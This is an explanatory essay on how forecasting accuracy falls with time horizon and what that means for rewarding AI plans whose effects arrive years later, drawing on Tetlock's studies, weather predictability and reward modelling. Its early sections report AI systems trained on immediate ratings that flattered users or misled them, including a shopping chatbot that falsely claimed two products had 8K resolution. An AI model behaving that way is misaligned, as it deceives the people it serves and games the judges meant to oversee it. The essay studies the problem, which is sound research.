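# How Human Forecasting Accuracy Falls with Time Horizon, and What That Means for Judging AI Plans

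## The problem of rewarding a plan before its effects are known

People forecast distant events less accurately than near ones. Researchers have measured this decline among political experts and in forecasting tournaments, economic projections and predictions about social programmes, and its size varies considerably among them. The time between making a forecast and learning the outcome is the forecast's horizon. How fast accuracy falls with horizon matters to anyone who must commit to a course of action years before seeing the results. It also matters to AI developers, who train their systems by rewarding outputs that a person or another AI system has judged to be good. When the output is a plan with distant effects, judging it requires forecasting those effects.

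Suppose a city asks an AI system how to secure its water supply for the next ten years. The system proposes several plans: one is to build a reservoir, another is to repair leaking mains and raise the price of water, and a third is to pay for a desalination plant. A judge, meaning the person or AI system that scores a plan before anyone knows its effects, has to score them today. The judge can check the arithmetic in the budget, find out who owns the land and ask an engineer whether the pumps are large enough. But the council wants to know whether the city will have enough water in year ten. The judge can only predict that, because it depends on rainfall, how many people move to the city, how households respond to higher prices and whether later councils finish what this one starts.

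### How a reward shapes an AI system

In reinforcement learning, a common stage of AI training, developers turn judgements into numbers and use them to change the system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Because people cannot rate every response, developers often train a second model to do the rating. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement. A "reward model" learns from users' feedback on a sample of behaviour, then supplies the rewards that train the main system.

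In this loop, information about the outside world comes only from the ratings. If the ratings of water plans rest on predictions, training pushes the system towards plans that the judge expects to go well, whether or not they would. The same problem arises if the developer skips the training and keeps the highest-scoring of many plans, which can magnify the judge's errors.

Waiting for the real results would remove the need to predict, but it is impractical when they take ten years to arrive. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, reports in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, took roughly 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. He considers these numbers small, which is true if each comparison takes minutes. A developer who waited for the reservoir to fill could update the model only about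 once a decade. The city would also build only one of the plans, so the others would never produce results to score.

OpenAI had a mild form of this problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the product change over time. OpenAI thought the new signal was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal. The company noticed the fault within days, but a city could not count on finding a fault in a ten-year plan that quickly.

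*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the mechanism better, with a controlled experiment. It distinguishes two ways of valuing advice. The "foresight value" is the user's average utility across possible states of the world, weighted by how likely the user thinks each state is after the conversation. The "hindsight value" averages the same utility over states drawn from a separate model of the world, which the conversation cannot influence. Because an AI system can change the user's beliefs through what it says, it can raise the foresight value either by giving advice that works out well or by making the user more optimistic about advice that will not.

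Liang and colleagues tested which of these training would favour by training shopping chatbots, with a larger language model playing the customers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. When the training used ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, and one chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then tested the chatbots with 200 people. Those advised by a chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their needs, and the regret rate was 64%. A chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome got a similar first rating, 3.69, but its second rating was 3.71 and the regret rate was 23%.

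The delay in this study was short, and a table already listed the facts about each product. The shoppers struggled because they lacked that information. A judge of ten-year plans may also lack information that exists, and much of the relevant information does not exist yet.

### The hope that judging is easier than producing

Much research on training advanced AI assumes that people can recognise good work they could not have done themselves. Leike and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly, writing that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." They supported it with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. If the assumption holds, people can train systems to do things beyond their own ability,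 because they only need to score the results.

Leike's later essay extends the argument to everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His best numbers come from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about twelve, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. However, two committees can agree about a paper and both be wrong about whether it will matter in ten years, and Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into the conference. The blog post *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) goes further. It argues that the ability to judge outcomes is probably easy to learn and so should carry over to new situations more robustly than other abilities, partly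 because reward models are often smaller and easier to train than the systems they help train. But a small reward model may learn very well which plans people like without learning which plans succeed.

This hope is harder to sustain when a plan's effects are delayed. In the network example, everything the checker needs is on the page. The water plan will be nearly as easy to evaluate in year ten, when anyone can check whether the taps work. Today, the judge must forecast what each plan would do, and the system that drafted the plans needed much the same forecast to draft them well. The judge still has some advantage, because finding a gap in a budget takes less work than writing the budget. But it is not obvious that judging is easier for the part of the question that depends on the future.

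Proponents of the approach recognise this. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects, such as those of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, among the reasons why people cannot evaluate some outcomes unaided. They propose training AI assistants on simpler tasks and having them help with the evaluation. Leike's essay describes a case in which such help might fail because an AI system designs a drug that it cannot explain, and human trials are too short to reveal slow-acting side effects. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is than generation when there is no feedback from the real world. His plan partly avoids the difficulty by aiming for an automated alignment researcher, which he says developers can supervise without relying on long-term outcomes. It is still disputed whether assisted evaluation is good enough even for that purpose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*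 (2026) finds it unclear whether the existing proposals work for research tasks without crisp answers.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers can measure how well a judge forecasts at a given horizon if the judge states probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the judge gives a 90% chance that the city will avoid water rationing for ten years. The score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the city avoids rationing and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Researchers average the score over many forecasts because a single forecast is little evidence of skill.

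The rule also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p. A forecaster who believes 90% but says 100% to sound decisive expects a score of 0.10, instead of the 0.09 expected from saying 90%.

A good average can come from different abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen: among all the occasions on which a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event occurs about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, beyond what the base rate gives. The base rate is how often events of that kind happen. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a standard formula that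 ties these together:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty here is x(1 − x), where x is the base rate. It depends only on the events and not on the forecaster.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 similar cities ration water within ten years, so the base rate is 20%. A forecaster who says 20% for every city has perfect calibration, no resolution and a Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster says 60% for 20 of the cities and 10% for the other 80, and 12 of the first group and 8 of the second ration water. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.12. Skill is accuracy relative to a simple benchmark such as the base rate. The second forecaster's error is a quarter below the benchmark's, which many researchers would write as a skill score of 0.25. For quantities such as inflation, the benchmark is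 often the historical average, and the longest horizon at which a forecast still beats it is the informative horizon.

### Chance, the base rate and distance

The popular claim that experts' accuracy falls to chance after five years conflates three similar-sounding findings about long-range forecasts.

"No better than chance" means no more accurate than random guessing, and how often a random guess is right depends on the question. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in his study of political experts, gave each question a complete set of non-overlapping answers. He therefore knew that a random guess would be right half the time on a question with two options and a third of the time on one with three. Many older collections of long-range forecasts have no such baseline, so it is hard to know whether their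 successes were impressive or easy.

"No better than the base rate" refers to a much tougher standard than chance. In the example of the 100 cities, saying 20% every time requires no knowledge of any particular city, yet it scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Experts can therefore be far better than chance and still be no more accurate than a table of past frequencies.

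Saying that forecasters do worse at long range than at short range compares them with themselves rather than with a benchmark. Even the raw scores can mislead here, because the share of events that occur changes with the horizon. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Of 42 questions, one came true within five years and five within twenty-five. A forecaster who knew only those two frequencies and stated them every time would have an error score of about 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at twenty-five. The error would more than quadruple, although the forecaster had no skill relative to the base rate at either horizon. The specialists also made larger errors at longer horizons, but they beat the base rate by wide margins at ten and twenty-five years, even though the researchers had calculated it with hindsight.

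If the judge does no better than chance, the scores are noise, and an AI system rewarded for them learns nothing about water. A judge who knows only how often ten-year water plans succeed must give every plan the same score, which may be perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the city choose. Separate base rates for reservoirs and pipe repairs would help somewhat. If the judge is just less accurate at ten years than at one, the scores can still favour the better plan, though with more mistakes. Resolution therefore matters more than calibration for ranking plans.

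### State forecasts and impact forecasts

Even a judge with a strong record may have earned it on state forecasts, which predict what the world will be like, rather than on impact forecasts, which predict the difference an action will make compared with not taking it. The researcher David Rhys Bernard drew this distinction in a Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* (superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments). He argued that impact forecasts are more relevant to people trying to improve the world.

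Suppose the judge correctly puts the chance of avoiding rationing at 90% if the city builds the reservoir. The reservoir achieves very little if the chance without it is 88%, but it is probably worth a great deal of money if that chance is 40%. The state forecast is the same in both cases and would get the same Brier score. To choose well, the judge has to forecast the result of each plan on the condition that the city carries it out, and then compare the forecasts.

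It is hard to say in advance whether judging plans is easier or harder than forecasting states. Some errors partly cancel when plans are compared. A judge who expects too much rain will expect it under both the reservoir plan and the pipe-repair plan, though the error raises the reservoir's estimated value more. But a plan's effect may be small compared with the effects of weather and migration, and nobody observes the city under the plan it rejected. People's record on state forecasts is therefore not enough to determine how well they would judge plans.

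Most of the evidence nevertheless concerns states, and Bernard wrote when reporting on his project that this was true of almost all previous forecasting research. One reason is the missing comparison, which researchers supply mainly through randomised trials. They assign a programme to some people at random and withhold it from others. The second group shows roughly what would have happened without the programme, so an impact forecast can be scored. *Forecasting Social Science* examines 53,298 forecasts of research findings, collected for 100 projects between 2020 and 2024. Among the 66 projects with results, the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well, although forecasters tended to overestimate the effects.

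## Why forecasts get worse with distance, in theory

Forecasters work from what they know today, and that information becomes less useful as the horizon grows. How quickly this happens depends on how present conditions affect future ones. For some simple relationships between the two, we can calculate the accuracy of the best possible forecast at each horizon. People's forecasts are usually less accurate than that, but the calculation shows how much of the decline in accuracy is unavoidable.

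### Fading memory

Many quantities fluctuate around an average. A drought lowers a river, and over the following years the flow returns to normal. In the simplest model of this behaviour, next year's departure from the average is a fixed fraction of this year's, plus a random shock. The fraction, written ρ (rho), is also the correlation between one year and the next. After h years only ρ^h of today's departure is left, so the best forecast is

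forecast = average + ρ^h × (today's value − average)

As h grows, this forecast approaches the historical average. It captures a share ρ^(2h) of the variance, the quantity's average squared distance from its mean.

If the flow of the city's river has a correlation of 0.4 from one year to the next, the best forecast captures 16% of the variance one year ahead and under 3% two years ahead. The water level in a deep aquifer changes more slowly and might have a correlation of 0.95. The best forecast would then capture 66% of the variance four years ahead and still 13% at twenty years. A person who used the same method for both would look more skilled at forecasting the aquifer than the river.

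Real series don't follow this simple model exactly. Diebold and Kilian's *Measuring Predictability* defines predictability as one minus the ratio of a short-range forecast's expected error to that of a much longer-range forecast. Using ten years as the long range, it estimates that US private investment was almost 80% predictable one quarter ahead, 20% predictable at one year and essentially unpredictable beyond two years. With a single fixed ρ, a series that starts at 80% would still be at 41% after a year, so investment became unpredictable faster than the simple model allows. Among the components of investment, changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable beyond a year, while spending on structures was still more than 20% predictable after five years, although that last estimate is quite uncertain.

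### Accumulating shocks

Some quantities have no average to return to. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random shock, so each shock has a permanent effect. Suppose the city has a million residents and unpredictable migration typically adds or removes 10,000 people a year. The best forecast for any future year is today's population. The error after h years is the sum of h independent shocks. Their variances add up, so the error variance is h times as large as after one year. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of h, from 10,000 people after one year to about 32,000 after ten and 50,000 after twenty-five.

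This error has no upper limit, but it may not matter much. An error of 32,000 people is about 3%, which is small enough for choosing the size of a reservoir. But if the council asks whether the population will be higher or lower than today, the forecaster can only guess, even one year ahead.

Forecasters usually have to judge a trend as well, and mistakes about trends build up faster. Someone who overestimates the city's growth by 5,000 people a year will be 50,000 too high after ten years, which is more than the typical effect of all the shocks combined. The error from the trend grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square root, so it eventually makes up most of the total error.

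A random walk has no stable historical average to use as a benchmark, but Diebold and Kilian's measure still works because it uses a distant forecast instead. Predictability at horizon j, relative to a longer horizon k, is 1 − j/k, so it falls in a straight line as j grows. The result depends on the choice of k. For example, a ten-year forecast is 50% predictable relative to a twenty-year one and 90% relative to a hundred-year one. The table compares this line with the curves for series that return to an average.

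| Type of series | 1 period ahead | 2 periods | 4 periods | 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to its average, ρ = 0.4 | 16% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Returns to its average, ρ = 0.8 | 64% | 41% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| Returns to its average, ρ = 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 13% |
| Random walk, relative to a 40-period forecast | 97.5% | 95% | 90% | 50% |

### Chaos

Forecasts can also fail when no new shocks arrive. In a chaotic system, almost identical starting states develop into very different ones, so a small error in measuring the present grows into a large error in the forecast. If errors double every two days, an error that starts at 1% of its maximum reaches that maximum in about 13 days. By then the forecast is no better than picking a realistic state at random.

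Better measurement keeps forecasts useful for only a little longer. Cutting the initial error to a tenth delays the failure by only 3.3 doublings, or under seven days, and each further week would require about eleven times more precision. These figures are slightly simplified, because growth slows as errors approach their maximum. They are also sensitive to the doubling time. In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Lorenz (1975) put it at two to four days for the atmosphere.

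In this ordinary kind of chaos, someone who could keep improving the measurements could in principle forecast as far ahead as they liked. Lorenz had argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is probably worse than that. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but errors in smaller motions grow faster. If they grow twice as fast at each step, the first halving adds three and a half days, the next adds one and three-quarters, and so on:

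7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely many halvings would only double the original range. Palmer noted that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

Weather forecasting has shown this same slow and difficult progress. Meteorologists conventionally call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal correlate with the actual ones at 0.6 or higher. By that standard, Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best forecasts are useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. They then ran high-resolution models from starting states that differed by only a tenth of current measurement uncertainty. After 15 days, one run predicted extreme cold over most of the contiguous United States, where temperatures had been normal to slightly warm. They concluded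 that measuring the atmosphere ten times better would extend useful forecasts by at most about five days.

### Testing the two-week limit with AI weather models

Researchers have recently reopened the question with machine-learning weather models, which learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. In everyday use, these models have improved forecasts modestly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing such forecasts in 2025. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that their errors up to about two weeks ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model. For rain and snow, this adds half a day to a day of range. Forecasting weeks three and four is still very hard, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

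In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. They adjusted each starting state until the model's forecast was as close as possible to the weather that actually followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset optimised over a longer period, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that no such starting states should exist if small errors destroy all predictability within two weeks.

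However, the adjustments may have corrected flaws in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the measurements or the model caused the original errors.

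Such models may also be unsuitable for testing the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that AI weather models are accurate partly because their training data leave out the small, fast motions that make errors grow quickly. They compared a version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time with one that steps forward one hour at a time. The one-hour version had learned from finer data. Tiny errors grew much faster in it, and its useful range was 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) likewise finds that four recent AI models do not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors well.

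Vonich and Hakim can reasonably reply that their forecasts followed the real weather, not just another run of the same model. Their results make the two-week limit less certain. But they chose the starting states with hindsight and have no method for finding them in advance, so for someone forecasting next month's weather, the practical limit is still close to the older estimates.

The two-week figure applies only to weather, and can't tell us how far ahead anyone can forecast elections or water prices. The arithmetic behind it may carry over, though. Wherever errors multiply, collecting much more information about the present extends the forecast only slightly.

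### Why some distant questions stay easy

Although daily weather is chaotic, anyone can forecast that July will be warmer than January in 25 years. Lorenz pointed out that regular cycles stay predictable, and that slow-moving parts of a system can make the rest partly predictable too. If sea temperatures change slowly and affect the weather, a forecaster can predict something about average conditions much further ahead than the day-to-day sequence. He also suggested that averages over longer periods might be predictable further ahead, with annual averages predictable two years in advance but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years in advance but not a hundred. His easiest example was the forecast that the next ice age will not begin within a century.

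Slow variables are less helpful for predicting what an action will do. Lorenz distinguished forecasting the future climate from predicting how doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would change it, which is close to the difference between a state forecast and an impact forecast. He concluded that the easier the first task is, the harder the second becomes. Slow natural fluctuations make the coming century easier to forecast, but they also make any single century unrepresentative, so researchers need much longer simulations to isolate the effect of carbon dioxide. A council would have similar trouble measuring what a conservation programme achieved during a wet decade.

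Distance also changes questions about whether an event will happen at all. If an event has probability f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant yearly risk of 1% compounds to 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common mistakes in this calculation. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100% for the century, while others average them and get 1%. Over 25 years, adding gives 25%, which is close to the correct 22%, but averaging still gives 1%, which is far too low.

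The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% has an average estimate of 1%, but should give the event a 20% chance over 25 years and only 47% over a century. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters much more at the longer horizon.

When a risk accumulates over time, forecasts can get worse with distance and then better again. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, even a forecaster who knows the exact probability expects a Brier score of about 0.01 when predicting whether it will happen within one year, and 0.17 within 25 years. The expected score is worst, at 0.25, at about 69 years, when the event is as likely as not to have happened. It improves to 0.05 at 300 years, because the event will almost certainly have happened.

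Skill relative to the base rate can even increase with distance. Imagine a region where half the dams have a 1% chance of failing each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. On a one-year question, a judge who knows which dams are which has only 0.4% less error than a forecaster who uses the base rate, because hardly any dam fails in either group. Over 25 years the judge has 9% less error, and over a century 31% less, because the gap between the two groups' chances of having failed grows. This holds only if the weak dams stay weak, since the judge's information goes out of date if engineers repair them.

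Tetlock and colleagues looked for this sort of stability when choosing their long-range questions. They wanted outcomes that change slowly, but often enough that forecasting them would not be trivial, such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. They compare the forecaster to a structural engineer, who cannot say exactly when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk builds up, given the slope, the soil and the foundations.

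### What the forecaster adds to the error

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that forecasters use their information perfectly. When they don't, their forecasts can become worse than the historical average instead of merely approaching its accuracy. One natural mistake is to assume that present conditions will continue. For a series that returns to its average, the error variance of this no-change forecast h years ahead is 2(1 − ρ^h) times the variance of the series, where ρ is the correlation between one year and the next. For the river, with a correlation of 0.4, the error variance is already 20% higher than that of the historical average one year ahead, and it approaches twice as high at long horizons. For the aquifer, with a correlation of 0.95, the no-change forecast beats the average for 13 years.

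Forecasters also have to learn the pattern from limited data. Breitung and Knüppel (2017), in *How far can we forecast?*, simulated a series with a correlation of 0.8 and forecast it with an equation estimated from 100 past observations. With perfect knowledge of the pattern, the error would have been 36% of the series' variance one period ahead and 83% four periods ahead. With the estimated equation, it was 40% and 92%. In another simulated series, the current value helped predict only the next period, and forecasts beyond that were about 3% worse than using the series' average. This helps explain why forecasts are informative only up to a finite horizon in practice, including the short horizons that economists have measured for growth and inflation. The share ρ^(2h) never quite reaches zero, but eventually the remaining information improves the forecast by less than estimation errors worsen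 it.

A poor long-range record therefore does not necessarily mean that the forecaster failed. Diebold and Kilian warn that the quantity may have been unpredictable. Comparing people who forecast the same questions can show which of them use the available information better. How the same people's accuracy varies from one quantity to another gives some idea of how predictable each quantity was.

How far ahead forecasts remain useful depends on what is being forecast, even within one plan. A judge of the city's water plans might be able to predict the state of the aquifer in year ten fairly well, the population to within a few per cent, and the chance of a dam failure from engineering records, but not whether that year will be dry.

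## Experts' political forecasts over one to twenty-five years

No equation gives the best possible forecast of an election or a war, so measuring how quickly political forecasts get worse over longer horizons requires collecting many of them and waiting for the outcomes. Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The scores in the book fell much less than they would have if experts did no better than chance after five years, a claim that comes from this project.

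### Who took part and what they forecast

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Forecasters rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. The Journal of Accountancy and other publications reported 82,361 predictions. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* gives about 28,000, probably because that figure counts the three ratings for each question as one prediction.

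Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two inside their own field and two outside it. The horizon depended on the subject. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Tetlock asked about taxes, growth and inflation over the next two and five years, and about control of established democracies after each of the next two elections. He asked about defence spending and alliances five and ten years ahead, and about national borders ten and twenty-five years ahead.

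Tetlock compared the experts with several benchmarks. The easiest to beat was chance, which gave each of the three outcomes a 33% probability. Collins reports that the experts barely beat it, though they did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields. Revisiting the project years later, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that specialists also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

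Much of the experts' error came from overconfidence. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (2017) that events experts considered 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. Experts also gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. But some people were consistently better than others, and those who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range ones, according to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. Short-range tests could therefore help a developer choose a judge, at least for the few years that the book's long-range forecasts covered.

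### How much accuracy fell between one year and five

Tetlock sorted the forecasts into two groups. Short-range forecasts looked one or two years ahead. Long-range forecasts usually looked three to five years ahead, with a few longer ones that had already come due. Open Philanthropy reproduces the average scores from the book:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short range | 0.023 | 0.027 |
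| Specialists, long range | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-specialists, short range | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-specialists, long range | 0.020 | 0.021 |

A calibration error of 0.01 means that the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and 0.04 means about 20. Specialists were off by about 15 points at short range and 16 at long range. A resolution of 0.01 means that forecasters predicted about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Specialists predicted about 16% at short range and 13% at long range, while the figure for non-specialists fell from about 14% to 13%. Random guessing has a resolution of zero, so specialists kept almost four-fifths of their advantage over it at long range. Non-specialists kept about nine-tenths, and their calibration improved slightly.

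These forecasters knew something about the future at both ranges, but overconfidence cancelled most of the benefit. Under the Brier score, a forecaster beats the base rate only if resolution is larger than calibration error. Specialists' resolution was 0.004 larger than their calibration error at short range and 0.005 smaller at long range, so they went from slightly better than the base rate to slightly worse. Non-specialists went from 0.001 worse to 0.001 better. Correcting the probabilities for overconfidence would have preserved most of the information in them, which a judge needs to rank plans.

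The short-range and long-range forecasts probably cover somewhat different questions, which makes their accuracy harder to compare. Economic questions came in two-year and five-year versions, but defence questions started at five years, so they could only count as long-range. This difference in subject may have caused some of the measured decline in accuracy or hidden a larger one.

### From "toward chance" to "chance"

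The five-year figure appears in *Superforecasting* (2015), a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. They write that beating chance was easiest one year ahead, and that accuracy approached chance three to five years ahead. Another passage, which Open Philanthropy quotes, is probably the source of the popular version. In it, they write that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out." They add that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or the economy ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and lucky hits.

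Neither passage gives the size of the decline, so a reader could easily conclude that accuracy fell to chance. Other accounts omitted the time horizon. The Journal of Accountancy, for instance, reported that the experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than monkeys' darts. Tetlock had made a similar joke about chimpanzees himself, but he and Gardner objected that a result about many questions had turned into the claim that all expert forecasts are useless. The British politician Michael Gove cited the research during the debate over leaving the European Union. Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading of the book" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

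Luke Muehlhauser examined the scores for a 2019 review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. He agreed that accuracy had declined "toward" chance, but the differences were smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. Tetlock and colleagues have since written that the original project did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it presented no data bearing directly on that question. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and there was little evidence of skill at that range mainly because hardly anyone had tested for it.

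### The shortage of long-range records

Muehlhauser had hoped to fill this gap with forecasts that people made decades ago for other purposes. He searched for studies that checked large collections of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, but found only a few, all with serious weaknesses. He then commissioned one of the research teams to check at least 400 more forecasts.

The old forecasts were hard to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated. Forecasters also often had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who produced or funded even the most prominent forecasting exercises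 never went back to check the forecasts.

Another problem with the commissioned study is that it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, someone predicted which antennas the deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The evaluators marked this as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the evaluators counted the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985.

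Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. He thought the ideal test would be an experiment designed in advance, with precise questions and stated probabilities, but its results would take at least ten years.

### The 25-year forecasts

Tetlock had already collected some suitable forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked small groups about events up to 25 years away, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. He had asked such questions only occasionally because hardly anyone involved expected forecasters to show skill that far ahead. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers about nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries) and changes in national borders.

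Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted only if it officially declared its weapons and carried out a verifiable test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change, either because a region seceded or because neighbouring states fought or negotiated. The researchers classified people as experts based on what they said about their careers and, in 1997, their publications. There were 15 experts on proliferation and nine on borders, and the rest were well-educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

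Three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers after carrying out tests, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The researchers had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so the three countries account for five events among 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%, including the secession in Sudan and Russia's border changes with Georgia and Ukraine.

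The table gives the Brier scores at each horizon. The last column shows how much smaller, in percent, the experts' error was than the error from always forecasting the base rate for that horizon. These percentages are approximate because they are calculated from scores rounded to two decimal places.

| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Score for stating the base rate | Non-experts | Experts | Experts' skill |
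|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | too few events |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33% |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 12% |

The proliferation experts' error, measured by Brier score, more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, but the error from stating the base rate rose even faster as more countries tested weapons. Skill, which compares the experts' error with the base rate's, is therefore a fairer measure than the Brier score alone. At 25 years the experts still had about half the base rate's error, so they were clearly less skilled than at ten years but still far better than chance.

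The error of forecasts about borders grew by about 0.005 with each additional year of horizon, compared with 0.002 for proliferation. Rising base rates do not explain the difference, because the error of the base-rate benchmark rose by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. At 25 years, the border forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the base rate, which was again calculated with hindsight.

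### When expertise helped

Across all three horizons, proliferation experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Nearly all of this advantage came from resolution, which was 0.046 for experts and 0.023 for non-experts. At the 25-year horizon, experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts.

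The researchers had suspected that experts might exaggerate the dangers they studied, but the proliferation experts did so less than the non-experts. When the experts put the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away." India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so nine years after the forecast.

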